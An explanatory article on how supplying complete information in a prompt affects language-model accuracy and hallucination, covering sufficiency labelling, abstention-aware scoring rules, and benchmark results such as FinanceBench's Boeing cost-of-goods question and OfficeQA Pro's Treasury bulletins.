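# Closed-context and open-ended prompting: how complete information affects language-model accuracy and hallucination

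## What a prompt supplies and what the model has to fill in

A closed-context prompt is meant to include all the information the answer needs, usually with an instruction to answer from that material. An open-ended prompt leaves the model to supply facts or assumptions itself. For example, a user who wants a figure from a company's income statement could paste in the statement, which makes the prompt closed-context, or type only the company's name and the figure wanted, which makes it open-ended. Models write fluent answers either way, so the wording of an answer gives little clue to whether a number came from a document or was made up.

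A language model continues text. It computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, adds one to the sequence, and repeats. The prompt is the text it continues, which may be a question alone or a question with instructions, earlier conversation, tables or a 200-page report. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, so a document that exceeds it has to be cut.

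### Where the facts in an answer come from

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that turn its input into its output, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Some of the information in that text can be recovered from the model afterwards. For example, a model prompted with "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with Budapest, although the prompt does not contain the answer (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026, *Memory vs. Context?*). Weights are also called parameters, so what a model learned in training and can state without a source in the prompt is called parametric knowledge. This knowledge has gaps and goes out of date. It is also hard to correct without retraining the model (Augenstein, 2026, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*).

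As a model processes each token in the prompt, it computes internal states that it uses to produce later tokens. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this activation memory. The model can use a fact it has just received, but its weights don't change, so somebody has to supply the fact again the next time. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example from football. Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has the old champions in its weights, but it can name the new ones if the prompt includes a sentence about the result.

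A model's weights act on the prompt, and both contribute to every probability it outputs. Nothing in this basic design makes the model use the document first and its memory second. To test how the two compete, researchers make them disagree. They write that the capital of Poland is London, ask for the capital of Poland, and compare the probability of London with that of Warsaw. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the more probable answer varies with the model, the phrasing of the question and even the surrounding text. How a model chooses internally is less clear. Researchers have located internal signals that they can adjust to push a model towards the prompt or towards memory, but *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) notes that an unmodified model may not be using those signals to choose.

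Even irrelevant text can interfere with a model's answer, so a longer prompt is not necessarily more complete. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "Who directed *The Dark Knight*?" when given the question alone, but may fail to do so when an unrelated passage about medieval poetry precedes it.

### Two terms that mislead

Despite the similar name, "closed-book" means nearly the opposite of "closed-context". In a closed-book test, the model gets the question and no documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual-accuracy tests from Google, separates the conditions. One test asks closed-book questions that the model must answer from its weights, another requires it to use a search tool, and a third provides a document and checks whether the answer stays within it.

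The term "open-ended" is more confusing, because people often use it to describe the form of an answer, as when an open-ended question invites a paragraph rather than a yes or no. In one guide, the software company Salesforce warns users that open-ended prompts leave too much room, meaning vague requests that the model has to complete. In another, it advises against "close-ended questions", meaning questions that produce a yes or no. The advice is consistent because the first warning is about missing information and the second is about the length and form of the reply.

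Whether a prompt supplies the information needed is independent of how free-form the answer is. The document test from Cheng and colleagues asks for long free-form responses, but its prompts are closed-context. A request for one company's costs in one year has a single number as its answer, but without a document the prompt is still open-ended in the sense that matters for accuracy, because the number has to come from the model.

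### Missing facts and missing intentions

A prompt can lack a fact about the world or about what the asker wants. Two small examples in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) show why the distinction is useful.

Suppose the question is what country Ali lives in, and the prompt contains only "Ali lives in Paris". There is a Paris in France and another in Texas, and the prompt doesn't specify which one Ali lives in. Joren and colleagues add a sentence in which Ali takes a train from Paris to Marseille, which makes France almost certain.

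A prompt can contain every relevant fact about the world without showing what the asker means. For example, a question might ask what sport Mia plays when the prompt describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. More text about the two women would not show which one the asker has in mind. Joren and colleagues still class this as sufficient context, roughly text from which a plausible, definite answer can be drawn, because it answers the question once the asker says which Mia they mean.

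Business questions have many gaps of this second kind. "Fiscal year 2023" may end in January or December 2023, depending on the company and how the asker labels fiscal years. "Cost" may or may not include interest.

The train to Marseille also shows that a model always uses some parametric knowledge, even with a closed-context prompt. The inference works only because one cannot take a train from Texas to France, which the prompt does not state. The model has to supply that fact, along with its knowledge of English, ordinary arithmetic and the meaning of accounting terms. An instruction to answer only from the supplied text therefore means that the *specific* facts should come from there.

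### Two kinds of hallucination

Hallucination usually means a plausible but wrong statement presented as fact. The statement may be false about the world, or it may lack support in the source the model was supposed to use. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, written by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues for the accounting and consulting firm EY, gives an example of each. A model that names Richard Nixon as the 44th president of the United States makes an error about the world. If a model is given an article on the approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and summarises it as a rejection, it contradicts its source. They call these internal and external hallucinations, but other writers use different labels, so it is safer to state which fault one means.

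The Ebola summary is wrong on both counts, but an answer can have just one of these faults. For example, a user in December 2026 might supply a 2024 magazine article that describes Argentina as the football world champions, and ask the model to say from the article who the champions are. "Argentina" is fully supported by the article but out of date, while "Spain" is true but unsupported. A checker who compares the answer with the article would therefore pass "Argentina" and fail "Spain", and one who compares it with the world would do the reverse.

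Grounding means tying each claim in an answer to a supplied or retrieved source. It protects against unsupported statements, but it protects against false ones only as far as the source is correct. Abstention, the other protection, means declining to answer or saying that information is missing. According to Joren and colleagues, a model should ideally answer correctly whenever the prompt and its own knowledge together are enough, and otherwise abstain or ask for more information. For the Argentina question, a sensible reply along those lines would say that the article names Argentina but dates from 2024, and that a later tournament may have changed the answer.

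### One question, five levels of information

To find out how much the supplied information matters, researchers ask a model the same question with more or less material attached. One example is the question "What is Boeing's FY2022 cost of goods sold (in USD millions)?", to which the answer is $63,078 million. It comes from *FINANCEBENCH* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues), a collection of questions about US-listed companies, each with an answer and the passage that supports it.

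Finding Boeing's 2022 cost of goods sold takes more than a simple lookup, because the income statement in its annual report has no line with that name and no line showing 63,078. It has separate lines for the costs of products and services, plus a small one for interest at Boeing Capital, which finances customers' purchases. The results that Boeing (2023) released that January have the same lines. When Boeing (2024) reprinted the 2022 figures a year later for comparison, the total had changed.

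| 2022 figures, USD millions | Published January 2023 | Published January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of products | 53,969 | 53,969 |
| Cost of services | 9,109 | 9,109 |
| Boeing Capital interest expense | 28 | no separate line |
| Total costs and expenses | 63,106 | 63,078 |
| Interest and debt expense (further down the statement) | 2,533 | 2,561 |

The $28 million has evidently moved into the general interest line, and the net loss for the year is the same in both versions. Islam and colleagues ran their tests in November 2023, before the second version came out, so their annotators presumably got 63,078 by adding the figures for products and services.

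In the closed-book condition, the prompt contains only the question, so the model has to produce the figure from its weights. A model whose training data end before January 2023 cannot have learned the figure and should abstain. A later model's training data may include it, possibly in both versions, among many other numbers about Boeing. To answer correctly, that model would have to produce all five digits for the right year and under the right definition, with nothing in the prompt to check them against.

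With web search, the model has to choose sources rather than recall facts. It writes a query, picks among the results and reads some of them. Islam and colleagues did not test this level, but the search test in the FACTS suite does, with other questions. For the Boeing question, a search can turn up either of two official press releases, which give different totals for 2022. A model that stops at the first one it opens may report 63,106 or 63,078, depending on how the search engine ranked them. To do better, it has to notice the $28 million difference and work out what accounts for it.

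A searchable collection is narrower. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a fixed set of documents and places the passages it selects in the prompt. Islam and colleagues built one index over 360 company documents and, as an easier variant, a separate index for each filing. With the shared index, the software has to find Boeing among 40 companies, then a filing that covers 2022, then the income statement inside it. The statement does not use the asker's phrase, so searching for that phrase is a poor way to find the page. The model sees only the selected passages, and if the statement is not among them, the model must answer from its weights or abstain.

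When the prompt includes the whole document, the model doesn't have to find the right filing, but it still has to find the answer in it. Filings can run to 250 pages. Islam and colleagues tested this setup on models with context windows of 100,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some filings were too long to fit, so they kept only about the first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens of those. In Boeing's report, the model has to find the income statement on page 53 and use the 2022 column, not the 2021 or 2020 columns beside it. It also has to pass over a line on page 26 called "Cost of sales", which gives $63,106 million. That line matches the question's wording more closely than anything else near the answer, but the benchmark's correct answer is a different figure.

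At the last level, called the oracle condition, the model receives the exact pages known to hold the answer. For questions about a financial metric, Islam and colleagues supplied the relevant financial statement, which in this example is the income statement. They call the setting unrealistic because someone has already found the right pages. The model still has to recognise that the costs of products and services together make up cost of goods sold, add 53,969 and 9,109, and leave out the 28.

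Leaving out the 28 is a choice of definition, and none of the five levels settles it. An analyst could defend 63,106, which Boeing itself called its cost of sales that year. Each step from the bare question to the exact page adds facts about Boeing, but only the wording of the question can show which definition the asker wants. Shoeibi and colleagues recommend prompts that fix the scope of a request, such as its period, and require evidence for the answer. For Boeing, that might be an instruction to add cost of products and cost of services for the year ended December 31, 2022, exclude Boeing Capital's interest expense, quote both lines, and report if either is missing. With the income statement attached, the model then only has to find the two lines and add them.

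## How completeness and reliability are measured

Annotators had already found the page that answers the Boeing question, but checking thousands of prompts by hand is slow. Researchers therefore need a definition of "enough information" that a person or a model can apply to any question and text. They also need a scoring method that distinguishes "I don't know" from a wrong answer.

### What counts as enough information

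Joren and colleagues call the text supplied with a question sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. A text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question needs specialist knowledge that the text lacks.

Some questions take several steps to answer. The model may combine facts from different parts of the text, but it should not add a connection that isn't there. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not show where Bob was born. The text would be sufficient if it also included the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

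When the question is ambiguous, as with the two Mias, the text is sufficient if it distinguishes the possible meanings and contains the answer for the meaning the asker intends. Boeing's income statement also seems to be sufficient, because it has the lines needed for either definition of cost of goods sold. A prompt can therefore count as sufficient even when the model still has to guess what the asker wants.

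Text that contains an ambiguous statement, such as "Ali lives in Paris", is sufficient only if it also includes a detail that shows which answer is right, such as the train to Marseille.

This definition can be applied without knowing the correct answer, so it works in a live system, where users' new questions have no answer key. Sufficiency therefore differs from entailment, which tests whether the text supports a known answer. A text that entails the known answer is always sufficient, but a sufficient text does not always entail the known answer. For example, if the answer key gives the birthplace of one John Smith and the text gives that of another, the text is sufficient because it supports a plausible answer, but it does not entail the answer in the key.

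A context can also be sufficient but wrong. The sentence "The capital of Poland is London" is sufficient context for a question about Poland's capital, and a model that answers "London" repeats its source's error. Sufficiency measures only completeness, so someone has to check separately whether the source is true.

### Labelling prompts automatically

To test whether a model could apply the definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of question and text by hand, then gave the pairs to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They deliberately made the pairs hard, so an insufficient text often still mentions the person or thing in the question. They instructed the model to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, and to answer them one by one before judging whether the text was sufficient.

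Gemini matched the human label on 93.0% of the pairs with one worked example in the prompt and on 87.0% without it. An entailment model reached 82.6%, and searching the text for the known answer reached 80.9%, but both of these methods need an answer key.

The 93% figure means 107 of 115 pairs were right, and the worked example raised that number by only seven. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit such a result, is about 87% to 96%. The pairs come from general question sets, many of them about well-known people and things, so the figure may not hold for a 250-page filing or a company's expenses policy.

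Other researchers have found lower agreement. *SkillPager* (2026) describes a method for selecting the parts of an instruction document that a task needs. It used the majority of three model verdicts to judge whether the selection was sufficient, and this majority matched human annotators on 82.3% of 96 pairs. The three verdicts had split on half of these pairs, which made the sample harder, but agreement was only 85.4% even on the unanimous pairs.

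A single accuracy figure can also hide errors that are mostly in one direction. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) compared a model's "answerable" and "unanswerable" labels with 226 human ratings. The model correctly labelled most of the unanswerable questions but only 40% of those that people rated answerable. Labels this strict would make prompts look less complete than they are.

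In another method, people mark which documents in a collection are relevant to each question, and a prompt that contains none of the marked documents counts as insufficient. But annotators miss relevant documents, so this label can be wrong. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) checked this with Qwen3-4B, a small model that was instructed to abstain when it had no documents and did so on 99% of turns. When it answered correctly from a supposedly insufficient prompt, the answer therefore almost certainly came from the documents. A benchmark that used these labels would have counted the correct answer as a failure to abstain.

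Labelling also shows how complete the standard tests are. Joren and colleagues used Gemini to label prompts from Musique, a set of multi-step questions that each come with 20 snippets of text, and it rated only 44.6% of them as sufficient. For FreshQA, whose creators chose web pages by hand to support each answer, the share was 77.4%. Some of the shortfall may be labelling error, but a prompt in the oracle condition can still lack something the answer needs, even though a person chose its pages.

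### Correct, wrong or no answer

A grader marks each of the model's replies as correct, wrong or an abstention. Joren and colleagues call wrong replies hallucinations, whether the model made something up or misread the text.

Three measures follow from these counts. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The wrong share is the share of all replies, including abstentions, that are wrong answers. The table applies these measures to two invented systems that receive the same 100 questions.

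| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 55 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Plain accuracy | 70% | 55% |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy | 70% | 91.7% |
| Wrong share | 30% | 5% |

Each of these figures can mislead when reported alone. A system that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the other 99 has a selective accuracy of 100%, and one that never answers has a wrong share of zero. The error rate also depends on the denominator. System B's five errors are 5% of all its replies, including abstentions, but 8.3% of its answers, and a user who acts on those answers faces the higher rate.

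A developer can often adjust coverage. Joren and colleagues attach a confidence score to each answer and withhold answers that score below a threshold. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually raises selective accuracy, so it makes sense to compare systems at equal coverage. Joren and colleagues found that combining the model's own confidence rating with a sufficiency label gave better results than the rating alone. The gain was more than 5 points at around 70% coverage for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one question set, but there was no gain for a smaller model on another set.

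### Making errors cost something

Plain accuracy gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same zero, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose a rule with a confidence threshold, *t*:

- correct answer: +1
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −*t*/(1 − *t*)

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right. If it answers, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. To maximize its expected score, the model should therefore answer when its confidence is above *t* and otherwise abstain. The penalty for an error is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, so the score is plain accuracy.

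At *t* = 0.75, System A scores 70 − (3 × 30) = −20 and System B scores 55 − (3 × 5) = 40. System A is ahead on plain accuracy, 70 to 55. The two systems tie when the penalty for an error is 0.6 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.375. System B is the better choice when a wrong figure does more harm than that.

The same rule can reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors, with 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error. A then scores 70 and B scores 55 + (0.75 × 40) = 85. Both versions of the rule always produce the same ranking.

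Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the rule, so that the model can take it into account. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give sample wording that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then sets out the points. (They list a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but their own formula gives 3.)

The reversal happens with real models too. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, without any documents to consult.

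| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Average score at *t* = 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.56 |

The older o4-mini has higher plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of its replies are wrong. With even a one-point penalty for wrong answers, it scores far lower than GPT-5-mini. Both models average below zero, so either would have scored better by never answering. In February 2026, the same was true of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt included the scoring rules.

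Some tests use much milder penalties. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026), which tests reasoning over long case files, deducts 0.2 points for a wrong choice on single-answer multiple-choice questions. At that penalty, a model gains on average by answering whenever its answer has more than a one-in-six chance (about 17%) of being right.

The rule penalizes all errors equally, whatever the threshold. An answer that overstates Boeing's costs by $28 million loses as much as an invented number. The rule also has no category for a hedged reply such as "probably 63,078, but check the definition", which may be the most useful reply.

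### Changing only the information

A fair comparison uses the same questions, model and instructions at every level of information and changes only the material supplied. Separate studies seldom meet this standard. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tools that detect hallucinations, reports that such studies differ in their models, prompts and generation settings. Its scoring leaves out abstentions. That suits a test of detectors, but in a comparison of systems A and B it would hide the 40 questions that B did not answer.

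Instructions alone can greatly change a model's results. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini, and its errors rose to 76.7%. Instructions for answering questions from documents also vary. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) told the model to answer questions about company filings from its own knowledge if no relevant passage was supplied. If another study told it to abstain in that case, a difference between the two error rates could reflect the instructions as well as the documents.

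Closed-context and open-ended prompts can share the same rule for missing information, answer format and stated penalty for an error. Their instructions can't be identical, because "use the document below" makes no sense without a document.

Even then, a model given a document may answer correctly from memory. One remedy is to ask every question closed-book first and remove those that models get right. Moharir and colleagues had three models try all 1,604 of their questions without the case files, and removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. The researchers had generated the case files themselves, so the models presumably got those questions right by guessing from general knowledge or the answer options. With public company filings, the filter would also remove questions about figures the models had memorised.

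The filter lets through a question that only one model has memorised, and it removes well-known facts, so the remaining questions are harder than the ones people usually ask. It also misses knowledge that helps only in combination with the text. After setting aside the questions a model could answer closed-book, Joren and colleagues still found that models answered some questions correctly from insufficient context. Reporting the closed-book score next to the others is safer, whether or not one filters.

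Prompt length is harder to separate from information, since a prompt with more facts is usually longer. If a model does worse with a whole filing than with one page, the cause may be the search for the right line or just the amount of text. A researcher can separate the two by adding irrelevant pages to the short prompt until the lengths match. Joren and colleagues instead capped the text at 6,000 tokens, and found that a cap of 10,000 would have barely changed the share of sufficient prompts.

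The order of a prompt's parts affects accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 small open models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and answer options, close to the result with no passage at all. In these models, the internal state for each token can draw only on what came before it, so when the passage comes last, the models process the options without it.

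The gap was 6 to 7 points for passages of about 70 tokens and 21 to 25 points for passages of about 200 to 300 tokens, so changing the passage length in a test may also change the effect of order. Repeating the options after the passage recovered about 8 points. Letting the models reason step by step cut the gap roughly in half, so current large models that reason before they answer may be less affected. Even so, a study that puts the document last in one condition and first in another measures the effect of order as well as the effect of information.

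### Errors in the marking

Some answers are marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. For example, a model that gives Boeing's own figure of 63,106 is marked wrong, though its answer is arguably right. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) found that 9 of the 150 public questions in the benchmark from Islam and colleagues were unusable because the source documents were broken or missing.

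Faults in the answer key matter more as models improve. *PRISM* (2025) reports that GPT-5, given the exact evidence, answered 146 of those 150 questions correctly. If two of the four errors were due to mistakes in the key, they would make up half of the measured error rate. A grader can allow for some of these faults by checking the source as well as the key. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), the grading model receives the context and a warning that the list of valid answers may be incomplete.

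Grading also introduces errors. The simplest method searches the reply for the exact reference answer, so it marks "August 13, 1896" wrong when the key has "13 August 1896". Joren and colleagues compared this method with a language model that judges whether the meaning matches. On Musique questions with sufficient context, the same Gemini 1.5 Pro answers scored 60.1% by exact search and 83.4% by the model grader.

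Exact search can also accept replies that don't answer the question. Asked about Amazon Prime Video's most watched premiere, one model described a plot about "the forging of the Rings of Power". The reply passed because it contained the title in the answer key. Kalai and colleagues note that model graders also sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Moharir and colleagues graded free-form replies with two models from different companies and averaged their verdicts, which makes it less likely that one grader's biases decide the result. Islam and colleagues avoided the problem by reviewing all 2,400 answers by hand.

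### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose a model gets about 85% of 150 questions right. If those questions are a random sample of the ones that matter, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 150), or about 5.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 91%. Halving that margin would require four times as many questions.

The margin of error for the difference between two such scores is wider, about 8 points, if each score comes from a separate set of questions. If both conditions use the same questions, a paired test can narrow the margin. It compares the two results on each question, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out.

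In an invented example, a model answers 118 of 150 questions correctly with retrieved passages and 127 with the exact pages, a gain of 6 percentage points. The outcome changed on 13 questions: 11 went from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong. If the exact pages made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur about 2% of the time. In a test that ignores the fact that both conditions used the same questions, the chance of a difference at least this large would be about 18%, which most researchers would call inconclusive.

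Pairing does not always make a result look stronger. The same gain of nine questions could occur if 30 answers improved and 21 got worse, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about a quarter of the time. The overall percentages are the same in both cases, so a study should also report how many answers changed in each direction.

Kalai and colleagues used a version of this test that works with any scoring rule. They took the difference between the two conditions on every question, flipped the signs at random 200,000 times, and counted how often the random flips produced a gap as large as the real one. *Bad Genius* (2026), which tests AI agents on the questions from Islam and colleagues, averages repeated runs of each question, then resamples the questions 20,000 times, keeping each question's results together. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but they don't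 increase the number of questions in the sample.

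## The same questions asked with less and with more information

Three benchmarks test models on the same questions with different amounts of information in the prompt. FinanceBench, which includes the Boeing question, uses company filings, OfficeQA Pro uses decades of US Treasury bulletins, and OKBench uses one day's news. In all three, accuracy rises steeply when the prompt contains the right pages. The number of wrong answers does not always fall, because it also depends on how often the model abstains when it lacks the information.

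### Company filings in 2023

Islam and colleagues ran their tests in November 2023, so the scores are out of date. GPT-5 has since answered nearly all of the same questions correctly from the exact evidence, and in 2026 a search agent came within two points of the exact-pages result. The results are still useful because Islam and colleagues tested models with everything from the question alone to the exact pages, and counted unanswered questions separately from wrong answers.

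The 150 questions are of three kinds. Fifty are standard analysts' questions, such as whether a company paid a dividend in the last year. Annotators wrote another 50 for particular filings. Software used templates to generate the other 50 from figures in financial statements. Template questions make up 78% of the full collection of 10,231 but only a third of this sample, so the scores don't show how a model would do on the whole collection.

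One researcher labelled each reply, and the team discussed the difficult ones. They accepted small rounding errors and valid answers that differed from the key. A right answer counted as wrong if its reasoning contradicted the evidence. A reply that explained where to find the figure without giving it counted as unanswered.

| What GPT-4-Turbo received | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong share of answers given |
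|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (closed-book) | 14 (9%) | 5 (3%) | 131 (87%) | 26% |
| Passages from one index of all filings | 29 (19%) | 20 (13%) | 101 (67%) | 41% |
| Passages from an index of the right filing | 75 (50%) | 17 (11%) | 58 (39%) | 18% |
| The whole filing | 118 (79%) | 26 (17%) | 6 (4%) | 18% |
| The exact pages (oracle) | 128 (85%) | 22 (15%) | 0 (0%) | 15% |

(For the closed-book row, Islam and colleagues print 126 unanswered questions, or 88%. That row would then add up to 145 instead of 150. Their total of 324 unanswered questions across all the systems works only if the number is 131.)

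With the question alone, GPT-4-Turbo declined 131 of the 150 questions and got 5 of the other 19 wrong. With the exact pages, it answered all 150 and got 22 wrong. Wrong answers rose from 3% to 15% of all questions because it answered many more of them, but the error rate among the answers it gave fell from 26% to 15%.

The 26% error rate comes from only 19 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 49%. It probably also understates how often GPT-4-Turbo is wrong when answering from memory, because the model chose which questions to answer, and some of the standard questions, such as what industry a company is in, need only general knowledge. If it had been forced to answer all 150 from memory, its error rate would almost certainly have been much higher.

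Passages from the shared index added 15 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. Restricting the search to the right filing added 46 correct answers and removed 3 wrong ones. Providing the whole filing added another 43 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. These are net changes from one row to the next, so some individual answers may have changed in the opposite direction.

Giving the model the exact pages instead of the whole filing added only 10 correct answers, or 6.7 percentage points. That is within the margin of error of about 9 points for two separate samples. A paired test might show whether the gain is real, but it would need the results for each question. The model had already made most of its improvement by the time it was given the whole of the right filing.

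Models generally did worst on the template questions, but GPT-4-Turbo did best on them when it had the whole filing. Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the difficulty was retrieving the right figures.

Whether more information is worth having also depends on how serious an error would be. The next table applies the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues to the same counts.

| What GPT-4-Turbo received | No penalty | 1 point per error | 3 points per error | 9 points per error |
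|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 14 | 9 | −1 | −31 |
| One index of all filings | 29 | 9 | −31 | −151 |
| Index of the right filing | 75 | 58 | 24 | −78 |
| The whole filing | 118 | 92 | 40 | −116 |
| The exact pages | 128 | 106 | 62 | −70 |

The shared index doubles plain accuracy, but it scores no better than having no documents when wrong answers carry a one-point penalty, and worse when the penalty is three points. At nine points every total is negative, and asking the question without documents loses the fewest points because the model hardly ever answers. GPT-4-Turbo was not told about these penalties and might have abstained more often if it had been.

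### Similar passages and a different model

Islam and colleagues also gave the shared index to Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Llama 2 answered the same number of questions correctly as GPT-4-Turbo, but it gave far more wrong answers.

| Model and index | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, all filings | 29 | 20 | 101 | 41% |
| Llama 2, all filings | 29 | 104 | 17 | 78% |
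| GPT-4-Turbo, right filing | 75 | 17 | 58 | 18% |
| Llama 2, right filing | 62 | 81 | 7 | 57% |

Both models used the same search software over the same documents, so they presumably saw much the same passages. When the passages didn't contain enough information, which was often, GPT-4-Turbo usually declined to answer, while Llama 2 usually answered anyway. Both models answered 19% of the questions correctly, but Llama 2 gave wrong answers five times as often.

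When the search covered only the right filing, Llama 2 gave 23 fewer wrong answers. GPT-4-Turbo gave only 3 fewer wrong answers, but it left 43 fewer questions unanswered. More complete information therefore reduces hallucination most clearly in a model that guesses, while in a model that abstains it mainly increases the number of questions answered.

### Decades of Treasury bulletins

Newer models gave a different pattern of errors on a harder set of documents. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the data company Databricks with 133 questions about US Treasury bulletins, which go back to 1939 and total 89,000 pages. Issues from before 1996 are scans of printed pages. One question asks for a linear regression of federal income tax receipts on the year, for fiscal years 1929 to 1942. The answer has to match the key exactly, apart from formatting.

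The questions are hard partly because of how the researchers chose them. They first removed questions that models could answer from memory, such as one about average forward interest rates in December 1995, leaving 246. They then set aside 113 as easy because two strong agents both answered them correctly. An agent here is a model that works in many steps with tools such as file search and a code interpreter. A low score on the remaining 133 is therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary questions about such documents.

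In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered fewer than 3% of the questions correctly from memory. They declined to answer only 10–15%, which implies that they answered more than 80% incorrectly. GPT-4-Turbo, also answering from memory, had declined 87% of the FinanceBench questions. The two tests used different questions and instructions, so this does not show that newer models abstain less in general. It does mean that most closed-book failures were wrong answers in the 2026 test and refusals in FinanceBench.

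Many of the wrong numbers were close. If the grader accepts answers within 5% of the correct figure, the models score 17–24% from memory. On one question about the federal debt ratio, they used figures from a different government office and the wrong definition of debt, and missed by about 0.5%. Such an answer might do for a rough estimate, but a reader who needed the exact figure couldn't tell from the number that it was wrong.

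Web search raised GPT-5.4's score from under 1% to 11.3%, the best result of the three. On about 80% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached its limit of 50,000 output tokens before answering, so its score in this condition mostly reflects that limit.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tested an exact-pages condition, in which the models could still search the web. They needed web search because 22% of the questions require an outside figure, such as a historical exchange rate. The fairest comparison is therefore between web search alone and web search with the pages. For GPT-5.4, adding the pages raised accuracy from 11.3% to 57.1%.

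| What the model received | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single call to the model* | | | |
| Exact pages, original PDFs | 57.1% | 36.1% | 52.6% |
| Exact pages, converted to text | 65.4% | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| *Agent with tools* | | | |
| Whole archive, original PDFs | 36.1% | 48.1% | 18.1% |
| Whole archive, converted to text | 56.4% | 54.1% | 29.3% |
| Exact pages, original PDFs | 54.9% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
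| Exact pages, converted to text | 65.4% | 66.9% | 46.6% |

In the rows marked "converted to text", Databricks' own software had first parsed each page into text and structured tables. In a single call, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 21 points compared with the original PDFs of the same pages. With the PDFs, models misread nested tables and took wrong digits from old scans, so a page can be in the prompt while the number on it is effectively missing. However, the parsed pages leave out charts, which about 3% of the questions need.

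The three agents averaged 34.1% with the whole archive as PDFs, 46.6% with the whole archive parsed, 51.6% with the exact pages as PDFs, and about 60% with the exact pages parsed. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues report an average relative gain of 16.1% from parsing, which matches the exact-pages results. The same calculation for agents that search the whole archive gives about 44%, so parsing helped far more when the agents also had to find the pages.

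The Treasury often revised a figure in later bulletins, much as Boeing's 2022 total changed a year later, so an agent searching for the right pages also has to choose between versions. Agents frequently stopped at the first plausible value, even when instructed to use the most recent one. A person who supplies the exact pages makes that choice for the model.

Even the best combination got a third of the questions wrong. Most of the remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong statistical formula, and some came from reading the wrong row or column. People also found the questions hard. On 30 questions from the larger set that includes the easy ones, the agents were faster and more accurate than three annotators who had helped write the benchmark.

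### Later scores on Treasury documents

GPT-5.5 improved on these results within months. Tang, Bilal and colleagues report in *Databricks partners with OpenAI on GPT-5.5* that the model scored 64.7% in a single call with the exact pages as PDFs, up from 57.1% for GPT-5.4. As an agent with the whole archive, it scored 52.6%, up from 36.1%. The difference between the two conditions shrank from 21 points to 12. Search does not account for all of that difference, because one score comes from a single call and the other from an agent.

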